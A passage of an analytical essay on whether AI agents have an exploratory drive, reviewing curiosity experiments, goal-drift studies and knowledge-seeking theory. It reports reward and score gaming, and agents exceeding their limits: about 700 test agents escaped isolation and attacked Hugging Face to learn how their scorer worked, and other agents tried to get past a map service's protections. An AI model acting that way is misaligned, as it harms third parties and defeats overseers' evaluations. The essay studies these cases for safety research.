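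The best evidence against the cheating explanation comes from changing the file name. On Terminal-Bench, the researchers also put the solution in a file called "README.md". An agent can't know that this file contains the answer until it opens it, and opening it counted as interaction. If many agents had avoided "solution.sh" because opening it seemed like cheating, agents should have opened "README.md" more often. The rates were almost equal, at 37.1% and 37.5%. Two other results also count against the explanation. More reasoning led to more interaction, and a message asking the agent to reflect on what it had just seen raised the rate from 37% to 53%.

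This makes reluctance to cheat an unlikely main reason on Terminal-Bench. It leaves more doubt about AppWorld, where no version had a neutral name and agents used the solution least. A direct test would add a sentence to the prompt allowing agents to use anything they find or, in another version, forbidding ready-made solutions. If neither sentence made much difference, reluctance to cheat wouldn't be the reason. If it is the reason, developers who train models not to exploit leaked answers would lower the models' scores on this test without changing their curiosity.

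The experiment can't distinguish a curious agent from one that cares only about the task, because both should open a file that might contain the answer. It mainly tests whether a model notices the gap. A model that wants to close every knowledge gap it recognises could still overlook the file because it doesn't recognise the file as one. The low rates are good evidence that these models don't investigate everything unfamiliar, but much weaker evidence about what a model does once it has recognised that it doesn't know something.

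### Curious answers and curious choices

In *Why Did Apple Fall*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) looked at knowledge gaps that an experimenter points out. They first gave nine models a questionnaire that psychologists use to measure curiosity in people. The models rated how well each of 24 statements, such as "I view challenging situations as an opportunity to grow and learn", fit them on a scale from 1 to 7.

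| Average self-rating | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek V3.1 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enjoyment of exploring | 6.58 | 6.08 | 7.00 | 5.03 |
| Discomfort at not knowing | 6.20 | 4.90 | 5.94 | 4.54 |
| Tolerance of stress | 4.40 | 3.45 | 3.92 | 5.36 |
| Thrill-seeking | 4.71 | 1.58 | 4.38 | 4.93 |

All nine models rated themselves above the human average on discomfort at not knowing and below it on thrill-seeking and tolerance of stress. These ratings are weak evidence of a drive, because a model can score high by writing what an eager assistant would write, without taking an extra step to find something out.

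The researchers therefore adapted three experiments in which the models had to make choices. In one, the model filled in the missing letters of a word and could then ask to see the answer. In another, it played a passenger in a submarine and chose between a window showing a known kind of fish and a window showing a random one. In the third, it chatted for ten rounds with a stranger played by another model, and the researchers counted the tested model's questions.

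The models' choices broadly matched their questionnaire answers, with both showing a lot of information-seeking and little preference for uncertainty. But these patterns often changed with the wording of the prompt and the context. Wang and colleagues think the patterns come from imitating human behaviour and from safety training rather than from an intrinsic drive to explore. The match between the two measures is consistent with this explanation, because a model trained on text about curious people could learn both how they describe themselves and how they act.

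The word game comes close to testing for an exploratory drive, because the model sees the answer only after it has guessed, when the answer can't earn it anything. But the model also loses nothing by looking, so even one with no interest in the answer has no reason to refuse. If each look took away a point, a request would be stronger evidence of curiosity, like the clicks in Golman and colleagues' puzzle experiment.

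The word game also helps explain why models can appear curious in it but incurious in Engländer and colleagues' experiment. Wang and colleagues asked the model whether it wanted the answer, whereas the agent in the planted-solution runs had to realise without help that a file was worth opening. A reminder to reflect made it noticeably more likely to do so.

### Choosing what to learn

In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026) let models choose which knowledge gaps to close. The models played a potion-brewing game that 175 people had already played. In each round, the player picked one of six potions as a goal, tried a sequence of two or four ingredients, and learned whether it was correct. After some practice, players had 144 rounds in which they could choose any potion, followed by a surprise test on all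 six. People earned nothing extra for learning the recipes, so any effort they made to learn was largely for its own sake.

A player who only wants to see successful potions can find one recipe and repeat it for the rest of the game. A two-ingredient recipe has 12 possible sequences, so even if the player finds the right one on the twelfth try, it can succeed in 133 of 144 rounds, or 92%. It will then know only one of the six recipes when the test comes.

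GPT-5 and Qwen3 32B behaved somewhat like this, succeeding more often than people in the free rounds but doing much worse on the test. People were right in 40% of the free rounds and 64% of the comparable test questions, because they spent many free rounds on potions they hadn't yet mastered. Most of the models also favoured easy potions and chose the same one repeatedly.

Results varied widely between models. Gemini 2.5 Pro explored about as much as people on several measures and got almost everything right in the test. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did poorly throughout, although it improved when the researchers replaced the potions with acrobatic moves. The fifth model, Centaur, was trained on data from psychology experiments to imitate human choices, but it didn't imitate them well here.

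This game comes closer than the others to measuring how much success a player will give up for information. Once a player knows one recipe, trying another means giving up an almost certain success for a small chance of one, and the new recipe won't make later successes easier. GPT-5 mostly did not make that trade. This is evidence against a strong general drive to close gaps, at least in that model with the minimal reasoning the researchers allowed in the main experiment. When they let it reason step by step, the drop at the test shrank somewhat, but its choice of potions changed little.

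Gemini's exploration is harder to interpret. It may have preferred learning to repeated success. But it may also have interpreted the game as a request to master every recipe, or expected a test afterward, in which case learning was only a means to another goal. An experimenter could distinguish these explanations by telling Gemini that there will be no test and that only successful potions count.

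Molinaro and colleagues also told GPT-5 and Gemini to behave like the students who had taken part. This had little consistent effect on how humanlike the models' choices were. The instruction to "be curious" on Terminal-Bench likewise didn't reliably produce curious behaviour.

### Thirty hours on an island

Unlike all of these experiments, the one in *Is this machine playing?* (Cloos, Norelli and colleagues, 2026) gave the model no task. The researchers connected 13 copies of an agent built on Claude Opus 4.7 to a simulated island and left each one there alone for 30 hours. The island had hills and platforms of various heights, including a tall column called the Spire, along with 12 cubes, a rock and a ring. The agent received text descriptions of its surroundings and could walk, jump, stop, and pick up, place and throw objects.

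Every hour, the researchers restored the island and cleared the agent's working context. The agent kept its persistent memory files, which covered past events and knowledge and techniques. Between resets, the agents stacked cubes, climbed, laid out patterns on the ground, and invented versions of basketball and bowling. Eight of the 13 agents reached the top of the Spire.

Some of this was clearly investigation. One agent noticed that a block flew unusually high when thrown during a jump. It guessed that the block took on some of the agent's own speed, which implied that a throw made while falling would go lower than one from the ground. It tested this and was right. Amayuelas and colleagues' third requirement calls for choosing actions to test predictions in this way, but one episode doesn't establish a general preference for informative actions.

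The agents learned little from other activities. The same agent spent most of its second 15 hours laying out a different pattern each hour, including stars and constellations. Another spent most of its run drawing figures, including a butterfly, a sailboat and a Christmas tree. It had tried jumping, wrongly decided that jumping was useless, and written itself a note not to waste time on climbing. An agent that wanted to reduce its uncertainty about the island could have used those hours better. Cloos and colleagues describe the behaviour as play, which is a better description than a drive for knowledge.

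### What the notes were worth

The team then tested whether the 30 hours had taught the agents anything. They gave each of the 13 agents four new tasks and an hour for each task, and compared them with 13 copies whose memory files contained only the original instructions.

| Task | Agents with 30 hours of notes | Agents with no notes |
|---|---|---|
| Build as many five-block towers as possible | 8 of 13 built more than two; the best built 16 | 2 of 13 built more than two; the best built 6 |
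| Put as many objects as possible on the Spire | 10.3 on average | 3.5 on average |
| Throw a block onto the Spire without climbing any platform | 3 failed | More than half failed |
| Build the tallest tower | Similar scores overall, but two agents managed only 4 blocks | Similar scores; every agent built higher than 4 blocks |

The model's weights were the same in both groups, so the difference must come from the notes. To see which notes mattered, the researchers erased every mention of one piece of knowledge from an agent's files, then ran the agent five times on each task with and without the edit.

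One agent had discovered, and noted down, that throwing the rock hard enough produces new cubes. The island starts with 12 cubes, enough for two five-block towers. The agent built six towers on average with the note and two without it, and its scores on the other tasks didn't change. A second agent had recorded the jumping throw. When the researchers deleted that note, the agent took 19 minutes to land a block on the Spire instead of 60 seconds. But it got more objects onto the Spire in the other task, apparently because it went back to placing them by hand.

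Notes could also hurt an agent's performance. A third agent had wrongly written that placing blocks was an unreliable way to stack them and that it should throw them instead. It built taller towers after the team erased the note.

These comparisons closely resemble Amayuelas and colleagues' fourth test, which keeps or wipes an agent's stored notes, but Cloos and colleagues measured task success rather than prediction accuracy. The comparisons are strong evidence that an agent can retain what it learns without any change to its weights, but they aren't evidence that the agent wanted to learn. As Nagel points out, an incurious agent can pick up knowledge while doing something else, and 30 hours of almost any varied activity might have revealed that the rock makes cubes.

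### Where the exploring came from

The agents had no assigned task, but one of their instruction files read "You are naturally curious. You get bored easily", and added that they loved exploring and learning new things. An agent that explores after reading this may be playing a character, much as it would play a lazy one if the file described one.

The experiment also didn't allow the agents to stop. The model frequently ended its turn as if it had finished, and each time the software sent the message "Please don't stop. Just continue doing whatever you want to do." Sometimes an agent answered with only a full stop and did nothing for a while. Cloos and colleagues report that without the hourly reset, agents became less active after a few hours and often fell into idle loops. So the 30 hours of activity were partly due to the software around the model.

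To see how much depended on describing the agent as curious, the researchers ran five more agents without that file and with a much shorter system prompt. They saw no clear difference in the range of activities, so the description wasn't necessary for the variety. It wasn't sufficient either, because five agents built on GPT-5.5 and five on Kimi K2.6 had the full description and did much less. Only one of the GPT-5.5 agents recorded building a tower, and as a group they spent more time resting or editing their files.

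The five runs without the description don't remove the other influences. The researchers report changing only the file and the system prompt, so the messages telling the agent to continue apparently stayed. The template for the memory file also stayed. It instructs the agent to record techniques, label untested ideas as hypotheses, and note what would confirm or refute them, which encourages the agent to think like an experimenter even without a description of it as curious. Five runs are also few, and the researchers measured variety against a fixed list of activities, which could hide differences in how much an agent experimented.

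The inclination to explore could also come from human writing. The model's training text included bowling, sundials and Christmas trees, as well as many stories about people who explore strange places. Cloos and colleagues argue that memorised examples can't fully explain the behaviour, because the island was new and the agents learned things there that helped them later. That is a good argument that the agents learned, but it doesn't show where their inclination to explore came from. A model could learn a great deal about a place no one has written about while imitating a curious castaway.

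A preference for learning that came from human text could still be a genuine exploratory drive. The island experiment couldn't test for one because the agents didn't have to give anything up to explore. Their choices would have been much more informative if they had earned points for a dull job and could leave it to test their throws.

If a model's curiosity comes from human text, a developer can't prevent it by changing the reward for searching alone. If it comes from a prompted character, changing the prompt may be enough. None of the experiments isolates the effect of gap-filling training. Wang, Molinaro, Cloos and their colleagues compared finished models that differ in size and data as well as training. Engländer and colleagues varied the training, but they trained models only by imitation.

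Measuring a model's curiosity before any such training would also be hard. Engländer and colleagues point out that a model fresh from pretraining can't work as an agent, so it can't take a test of agent behavior. Researchers would first have to teach it to use tools, and the training examples could change its curiosity too.

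## How information-seeking can change goals during long tasks

Even without an exploratory drive, an agent that starts out looking things up only to complete its task can end up putting learning first. On a task that lasts hundreds of steps, each search can turn up something else the agent doesn't know, and pursuing it can distract the agent from the original instruction. Tests of how a model reacts to a particular knowledge gap can't show this change, because it builds up over the course of a task.

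### How a question becomes a subgoal

Suppose a hospital asks an agent to recommend one of two air filters by the end of the day. The agent notices that it has no information about how loud they are, so it sets a subgoal of finding out. It finds two test reports with conflicting results. To decide which one to trust, it looks up how each laboratory measured noise, and learns that the measurement standard changed a few years ago. It adds "find out what changed in the standard" to its to-do list.

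The agent has a reason for every step, but by the fiftieth, its context contains one line about the recommendation and thousands of words about acoustics, so reading more about acoustics is a natural continuation. The item on the list also looks like an instruction, and doesn't show that noise mattered only for choosing a filter. If the agent learns that one of the filters is out of stock, the noise question no longer matters. An agent that had kept track of why it was asking would drop the question, but one with only the list might keep researching it.

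*Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses "goal drift" for cases where a temporary subgoal comes to dominate the overall task, even though each action may look reasonable on its own. In one of its examples, an agent that verifies answers puts too much weight on accepting only those that are beyond doubt. The agent keeps working to close a knowledge gap after the answer is already safe enough to use.

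An agent can lose its goal in at least two ways, which *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026) calls binding drift and commitment drift. In binding drift, the context still contains the goal and the things it concerns, but the model loses the connection between them. The hospital's agent would still have the instruction and the note about the standard, but would no longer treat the note as serving the instruction. In commitment drift, the goal is missing from later contexts. This could happen if the agent's software summarised a full context and kept the material on acoustics but left out the recommendation. Restating the instruction would supply what the summary left out, but after binding drift it might not reconnect the note to the instruction.

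The agent hasn't necessarily acquired a new final goal in either case. Reminding it that the recommendation is due would be a simple check. If it goes back to the filters, it had probably lost track of what it was doing. If it acknowledges the reminder but keeps reading about acoustics, a habit or a preference for learning becomes a more plausible explanation.

### How far one question can lead

A simple model, meant only as an illustration, shows how quickly such detours can grow. Suppose that each question the agent closes leads it to pursue m new ones on average. The original question leads to m others, those lead to m × m more, and so on:

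expected total = 1 + m + m² + m³ + … = 1 / (1 − m), if m is below 1

| New questions pursued per closed question (m) | Expected total, including the original |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 10 |
| 0.95 | 20 |
| 1 or more | No finite expectation |

Small changes in m matter most when m is close to 1. Raising m from 0.5 to 0.6 adds half a question to the expected total, while raising it from 0.9 to 0.95 adds ten.

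Run lengths can also vary widely around the average. If the number of new questions follows a Poisson distribution (a standard model for counts of chance events) with m = 0.9, about 41% of runs end after the original question, and a small number of very long runs bring the average up to 10. A developer who read five transcripts could easily conclude that the agent never wanders.

It helps to split m into two parts:

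m = new gaps noticed per answer × share of them pursued

An agent that notices three new gaps per answer and pursues 30% of them pursues an average of 0.9 new gaps per answer (m = 0.9). If gap-filling training leads it to notice four per answer and it still pursues 30%, m rises to 1.2 and the expected total number of gaps pursued is no longer finite. An exploratory drive would instead raise the share pursued, but so would poor judgement about relevance or training that didn't penalize searches. Some topics also raise more new questions than others, particularly those on which sources disagree. And if the task is impossible, the agent never finds the answer that would make the remaining questions unnecessary.

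A stopping rule can limit either the share of gaps the agent pursues or the total number of questions. The hospital's agent could pursue a question only if the answer might change its recommendation by enough to justify the search. If it notices three gaps per answer and one in ten meets that standard, it pursues an average of 0.3 new questions per answer (m = 0.3), and the expected total is about 1.4. A limit on depth keeps the total finite whatever m is. With m = 1.2 and no question more than three steps from the original, the expected total is 1 + 1.2 + 1.44 + 1.728 ≈ 5.4. A fixed budget of searches also guarantees that the agent stops, but it may stop without an answer. For example, an agent that always pursues its newest question could spend the whole budget on acoustics and never return to the filters.

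The model assumes that m stays constant, but a real agent might run out of new things to ask or become more selective as its budget runs low. The model also leaves out the agent's goal. An engineer tracing a fault in an aircraft may have to answer ten other questions to answer the original one, and all ten may matter. A large number of questions therefore shows that the work has spread, but goal drift begins only when the agent pursues questions that can no longer affect the task.

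### Context, notes and weights

How long a change of priorities lasts depends on where it is stored:

| Where the change is | What it affects | What would remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Working context | The rest of this session | Clearing the context |
| Persistent memory | Later sessions that read the same notes | Editing or deleting the notes |
| Weights | Every copy of the model, on any task | Further training |

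Notes can carry a subgoal into a session where the agent has no other record of how the subgoal arose. On the island, for instance, a note that came from a mistake kept one agent from climbing long afterward. The effect can be much larger when the notes contain unfinished questions. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, gives an example in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. One agent concluded that its task was impossible and passed a file of findings and projects to a newly started agent with the same task and a much larger budget. The new agent skipped a line of inquiry that the notes described as finished, took up others, and went on to direct work by hundreds of agents. Although these were two separate agents,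 the second began in the same position as an agent that returns to its work with a clear context and its old notes.

The weights change only if a developer later trains a model on such runs, and the result depends on the training method. Suppose a successful run contains ten searches that helped and ten that didn't. Training a model to imitate the run makes all twenty more probable. Reinforcement learning that compares several attempts is more selective. If useless searches are as common in failed attempts as in successful ones, the updates for them roughly cancel out. But if agents that make more useless searches also tend to check their work more, training can reinforce those searches even though they never helped.

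No known study has tracked whether a detour in one agent's context affects another model's weights. METR did not investigate whether the main model in the July incident might have supplied other models' training data, because that was outside the agreed scope. Goal drift that disappears when someone clears the context isn't an exploratory drive, since it doesn't last. Drift that survives in notes does last, but the same model with an empty memory file wouldn't have it, so it belongs to the model and its notes together.

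### When a temporary goal outlasts its purpose

The best evidence that a means can displace the goal it was meant to serve comes from experiments that did not study curiosity. In *Technical Report*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) had language-model agents manage a simulated investment portfolio. The system prompt gave each agent a goal, such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. Some stocks served this goal and others served the opposing goal of profit, so the researchers could tell from an agent's trades which goal it was following.

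In the most relevant test, the prompt told the agent to pursue profit first, as a temporary step towards reducing emissions. Once the fund reached a certain size, the agent had to notice and switch back to reducing emissions by buying low-emission stocks and selling the rest. The temporary phase lasted up to 64 trading quarters, or more than 90,000 tokens, and the researchers scored the next ten quarters. They designed the test to look for early signs of what they call intrinsification, in which an AI adopts an instrumental goal as a permanent one.

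Two scores measured drift, each from 0 to 1. The score for drift through action was the drop in the share of available money that the agent put into low-emission stocks, compared with a run that had no temporary phase. If that share was 80% in the comparison run and 60% in the test, the score was 0.2. The score for drift through inaction was the extra share of the final portfolio still in high-emission stocks.

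All four models drifted more after longer temporary phases, but by very different amounts. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never drifted through action in 240 runs, even when messages from colleagues and investors urged it to keep pursuing profit. It drifted slightly through inaction, but only in the hardest conditions. Drift scores were consistently higher for inaction than for action. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, bought the right new stocks but increasingly failed to sell the old ones. A research agent with the same weakness might return to its report when told to but leave its side investigations running.

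When the researchers asked the agents at the end of a run what their goal was, their answers largely matched their trades. With the added pressure, GPT-4o mini named a goal in line with profit in a large majority of runs, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet never did. So for some agents, the temporary goal had replaced the original one in both their answers and their actions, at least until the context ended.

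Arike and colleagues then tested what causes the drift. Distance from the original instruction seems to explain little of it, because most of the drift disappeared when they replaced the temporary phase with one message of the same length that repeated a single token. In another version, they kept the messages to the agent but replaced its past replies with random strings, and drift rose with the number of random replies. They conclude that agents drift mainly because they copy the pattern of their own earlier behaviour. However, an agent that copies random strings can't trade at all, so it gets the maximum drift score without having adopted any goal. Most of the correlations behind this conclusion were also not statistically significant, and the researchers call the result only suggestive.

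If pattern-matching is the cause, an agent that has searched 50 times is more likely to search again, whether or not anything remains to find out, because its context contains 50 examples of searching. A preference for learning would also make the agent likely to keep searching. To distinguish the two explanations, an experimenter could have one group of agents do research and another rename files for an equally long time, then tell both to stop and write a report. If both groups keep doing their original task for equally long after that instruction, they are continuing a pattern, but if the research group continues for longer, something about finding things out is making it continue.

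### Drift that agents inherit

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated that experiment with newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B. They give the example of an agent that might mistake an instrumental goal, a thorough literature review, for its true goal of completing a research project. But their experiments used the same choice between profit and emissions as the earlier one.

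Every model except GPT-4o mini kept to its assigned goal almost perfectly through 30 quarters of direct pressure. Menon and colleagues then had GPT-4o mini play a game until it drifted from its goal, and gave the full record of that game to a newer model to continue. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued to drift, though they had kept to the goal in their own games. Versions that reason before answering resisted drift better, but only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the assigned goal.

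A temporary phase had a similar effect. When other models took over from GPT-4o mini ten quarters after a 32-quarter temporary phase, only GPT-5.1 consistently corrected the portfolio within the next ten quarters. Most of the others recognised the right goal and put new money into the right stocks, but kept the old ones. Menon and colleagues count this as drift, since the prompt required the agent to use its whole budget, including existing holdings. It could also be that the agent kept its goal but carried it out poorly. GPT-5-mini consistently recovered fully when the prompt included the sentence about existing holdings, but struggled to do so when the prompt left it out.

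Putting the developer's instructions above the user's doesn't reliably protect an agent from drift caused by its own history. In a separate test, the developer's prompt set one goal and a user message set the opposite one. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini, which also resisted drift, followed the developer every time. Qwen3-235B followed the developer next most often, although it had drifted easily in other tests. The Gemini models usually followed the user, although they had drifted less than Qwen3-235B in several of those tests.

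These results make the route through persistent memory more plausible, because a model can take on priorities from work it didn't do. But the agents inherited a full transcript. A page of notes might have a weaker effect, or a stronger one if it presented the subgoal as settled. Both teams also tested goals written in prompts, not preferences learned in training. A follow-up could use the same method on a model before and after gap-filling training, with research as the temporary phase. If training made the model slower to return to its assigned goal after research but not after trading, it would have made information-seeking harder to give up.

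### What the Hugging Face agents wanted to know

In two incidents in 2026, agents trying to get information went far beyond their instructions. Their behavior could look like curiosity in both cases, so their motives matter more here than their methods.

The first began during tests on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises in which an agent must retrieve a hidden piece of data by using one specified software flaw. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the exercises cannot be solved that way. Roughly 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face.

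In July, Fortune (2026) reported that the agents were looking for answers that would let them pass the test. METR's August investigation suggests that their main motive was instead to understand how the automatic scorer worked. The agents' situation supports METR's reading. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the correct answers, but they believed that the scorer would read the record of their work and fail any agent that hadn't used the specified flaw. More answers were therefore of limited use, while information about the scorer seemed very valuable.

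As far as METR could tell, OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so the agents spent days on a question that apparently had no bearing on their results. But the value of information to an agent depends on what the agent believes, and these agents believed the answer would decide whether they passed.

METR had AI agents read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and label their apparent reasons. An agent could have several:

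| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

About 60% of the agents were labelled as motivated mainly by the scorer, and about 30% by solutions or records. METR's staff didn't have time to check these labels in detail. GPT-5.6 Sol, which assigned them, was also one of the models that took part in the attack, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. The overall pattern is more trustworthy than any single figure because it agrees with the messages the agents sent one another.

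The 44 cases of opportunistic exploration are the most suggestive of curiosity. METR found that agents often had no clear account of how the attack would help them and just hoped to find something interesting to share. In METR's paraphrase, one agent decided to build a tool for others partly "for the intellectual value". But an agent that cares only about passing may also search without expecting to find anything in particular.

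Some agents gave up their own chance of passing to produce information for the group, which resembles the test for an exploratory drive. But these sacrifices are better evidence of a willingness to help other agents than of a desire to know, because other agents hoped to use the information to pass. Several of these agents also believed they had already ruined their own chances by seeing the answer too early. One concluded that its prospects were "maybe already near zero", although it still had a very large budget.

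The agents' behavior after a failed search also counts against curiosity. One important coordinator sent agents to look for a connection between Hugging Face's systems and the programs in the exercises. When they found none, it seemed to lose interest, although a curious agent with access to a large company's systems would have had plenty left to learn. This evidence is weak, because the transcript ends soon afterwards and the coordinator may have run out of budget.

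The incident does show one question leading to another. When an agent's workspace reset unexpectedly, other agents looked for the cause, on the theory that a reset might help them get a pass. They proposed memory errors, abandoned this explanation when more cases came in, and made several wrong predictions. Eventually one agent built a system to record resets automatically, and METR believes it revealed one somewhat minor detail. METR found it hard to tell how much of the agents' joint work helped them and how much only distracted them.

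Score-seeking explains the behaviour better than simple task completion does. The task was to use a particular flaw, and once an agent had concluded that the flaw was useless, it had little to gain from the scorer's code if it wanted only to complete the task. In its summary, OpenAI describes the agents' actions as misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks. That fits an agent that wants a passing result, whether or not it has done what the test was meant to measure. The agents' messages also influenced their behaviour, because an agent may have treated a coordinator's assignment as an instruction. One researcher told METR that the agents had learned in training to collaborate in some situations, but METR did not investigate how training had led to the attack.

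### A question about a zoo

The other incident began with a much more ordinary task. Between 28 September and 8 October 2026, agents running on the Chinese company Tencent's cloud repeatedly tried to get visitor information from Amap, a map service owned by Alibaba. The research group Swarmchasers traced the activity. TechRadar's *Some agents exhibited unintended web-browsing behavior* describes a typical task as finding out which entrance to a place such as Chengdu Zoo most Amap users choose. Tencent confirmed that the agents came from evaluations of other companies' models and said it had found no evidence of deliberate targeting or coordination.

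Swarmchasers recorded 2,818 attempts, most of which failed, according to The Indian Express's *China’s Tencent says AI agents showed unintended browsing behaviour*. That total doesn't measure how persistent any one agent was, because the attempts covered many places and the group had earlier estimated up to 15 simultaneous runs, according to Exame's *Agentes de IA tentam driblar proteções do 'Google Maps' chinês* (2026).

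According to a Bloomberg Opinion column in Mint, the researchers contacted the agents and let a journalist question them. The agents replied that they were trying to answer users' questions as accurately as possible. This motive is plausible, but the agents' statement is weak evidence for it, because the researchers had attracted them with hidden text that contained false claims, and there were signs that some agents had detected that they were being observed. In Arike and colleagues' simulation, agents' stated goals matched their trades, but those researchers could check the stated goals against a full record of what each agent did. Nobody outside Tencent has published such a record in this case.

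The subject of the requests is better evidence, because they generally concerned entrances, parking and arrival figures, which were the focus of the tasks. An agent that wanted knowledge for its own sake could have read about the animals, or about anything else that was easier to reach. The task required agents to find the entrance figure, so their continued search for it can be explained without an additional desire for knowledge. Pattern-matching may also have contributed to the search.

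Rowan Howard-Jones, one of the researchers, says in the column that if she asks an agent for her bank balance and forgets to supply her login details, the agent shouldn't hack the bank. An agent that did would have kept its assigned goal but ignored limits that its user took for granted. The zoo agents may have done the same.

It is harder to tell whether the agents wanted a correct answer or a good score. TechRadar's *Thanks again for your help!* describes an agent that thanked the researchers after confirming that six location labels matched results it had obtained independently. An agent might check its work like this to be accurate, to feel sure, or to satisfy a grader. Perfect training scores couldn't distinguish these motives in the document-search example either. The agents' final answers would help, because after an unsuccessful search, an agent that cared about accuracy should admit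 that it couldn't find the figure, while one that cared only about its score might invent a plausible entrance if a guess could earn credit. But the researchers couldn't determine whether any agent had read its results or completed its task.

### Evidence that would separate the motives

The surest way to separate these motives is to change the situation and see whether the agent's behaviour changes. A developer with a saved transcript could restart an agent just before it began to overreach, alter one fact, and run it many times:

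| What the developer changes | If it wants to complete the task | If it wants the score | If it is curious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awards a pass at once but lets the agent continue | Keeps working on the task | Stops | Turns to whatever it still doesn't know |
| Supplies a full description of the scorer | Has little use for it | Uses it and stops investigating the scorer | Reads it, then looks for another open question |
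| Supplies the answer with reliable evidence | Submits it | Submits it if it will score | Submits it, but may continue with side questions |
| Deducts marks for looking up a fact that can't affect the result | Doesn't look | Doesn't look | Looks if the deduction is small enough |

The second change would be especially informative in the Hugging Face case. Suppose 90 of 100 restarted agents joined the attack when given no new information about the scorer, but only 5 of 100 joined after reading how it worked. Score-seeking would then explain nearly all of the behaviour. If 60 still joined after reading how the scorer worked, the developer would have to look for another motive, and could remove the other agents' messages to see whether curiosity or cooperation was responsible.

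Outside researchers can't run this experiment on the main model. About 95% of the agents METR identified came from an internal research model that METR couldn't query, and OpenAI says it has since deactivated that model and restricted access to it. Most of the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available, so researchers could try restarting those runs. For the zoo agents, researchers would first need to learn which models were used and how the evaluation scored an honest failure. To connect any remaining curiosity to gap-filling training, they would have to repeat the runs with a version of the same model from before that training.

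## What an agent would do if knowledge were its final goal

The agents in the Hugging Face and zoo incidents seem to have wanted information mainly as a means to something else. Theorists have also studied an agent that wants only information. Nobody could build this agent in full, because it would have to consider every world that a computer program can describe. But its goal is defined precisely enough that theorists can work out much of what it would do, which is harder for a language model with a slight preference for discovery.

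### An agent that only explores

*Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (Orseau, 2011) proposed an agent whose goal is to explore its whole world as well as possible, without a teacher or outside reward. The agent starts with a list of possible worlds, each with a probability. Every observation rules out the worlds that contradict it, and the agent chooses the actions it expects to rule out as much probability as possible by some future date.

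Suppose four worlds are equally likely and the agent has time for one action. Opening a door would reveal whether it is in world 1. Pressing a switch would narrow the possibilities to either worlds 1 and 2 or worlds 3 and 4. Opening the door would leave one possible world a quarter of the time and three otherwise, so on average 62.5% of the original probability would remain. The switch always leaves 50%, so the agent presses it.

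An ordinary reinforcement learning agent must split its time between trying new things and repeating what already works. This agent doesn't face that choice, because exploring is its only goal. However, the 2011 design works only in deterministic worlds. In a random world, the noisy-television problem can recur. Orseau says in the 2013 MIRI interview *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* that the agent may mistake noise for information and "stare at a detuned TV screen forever".

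*Universal knowledge-seeking agents for stochastic environments* (Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter, 2013) replaced the earlier goal with expected information gain. The new agent doesn't count noise as information, and it learns to predict even the consequences of actions it doesn't take. According to *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), the two goals coincide when the world is deterministic.

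### A ceiling on what there is to learn

An agent that wants information gain can run out of things to want. Let θ be the true world and s₁ to sₙ the agent's observations. The chain rule of information theory divides the agent's initial uncertainty into what each observation can be expected to reveal and what remains at the end:

H(θ) = I(θ; s₁) + I(θ; s₂ | s₁) + … + I(θ; sₙ | s₁, …, sₙ₋₁) + H(θ | s₁, …, sₙ)

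The last term can't be negative, so the expected gains can't add up to more than H(θ). For example, an agent that starts with 1,048,576 equally likely worlds has 20 bits of uncertainty, so it can expect to gain at most 20 bits in its whole life. Twenty perfect yes-or-no tests would provide all of them, while weaker tests would spread them over more observations.

*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) describes two reward-seeking agents that explore for information gain. They explore less and less because there is only a finite amount of information to gain. An agent that wants surprisal has no such limit, since each flip of a coin it knows to be fair gives it another bit of surprisal.

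The ceiling limits how much a curious agent can learn, but not how much effort it puts into learning. The agent might get the first 19 bits from a library and need a particle accelerator the size of a country to get the last one. If knowledge is its only final goal, it has no reason to skip that last bit.

The agent may also never reach complete knowledge. Suppose the only thing it doesn't know is whether a coin lands heads 60% or 40% of the time. That is 1 bit of uncertainty, and the first flip removes about 0.03 bits on average. More flips bring the agent closer to certainty but never all the way, so it always has a reason to keep flipping.

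The real world also keeps producing new facts as people write books, species evolve, and companies open. If each day adds 2 bits that the agent wants to know, its ceiling rises from 20 bits to 2,020 after 1,000 days. The mathematics still holds, but only because future facts count as part of the initial uncertainty, which may then be enormous or infinite.

Finally, the ceiling assumes that the agent remembers everything. A language-model agent that loses its context can learn the same 20 bits twice. An agent that wants to know things therefore has a reason to keep good notes, but one that wants the experience of finding things out might do better to erase them so that it can learn the same things again.

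### Why it would not fool itself

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, also from 2011, Ring and Orseau asked what different agents would do if they could falsify their own observations. They imagined a "delusion box" between the agent and the world, which the agent can program to replace anything it would have seen with anything it likes. A robot that can tape a photograph over its camera has a crude delusion box.

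| Agent | What it values | What it does with the box |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeker | A reward signal between 0 and 1 | Sets the signal to 1 and leaves it there |
| Goal-seeker | Observations that show it has reached its goal, the sooner the better | Shows itself those observations if that is quicker than reaching the goal |
| Prediction-seeker | Predicting its next observation correctly | Shows itself something easy to predict |
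| Knowledge-seeker | Ruling out possible worlds | Avoids constant use of it |

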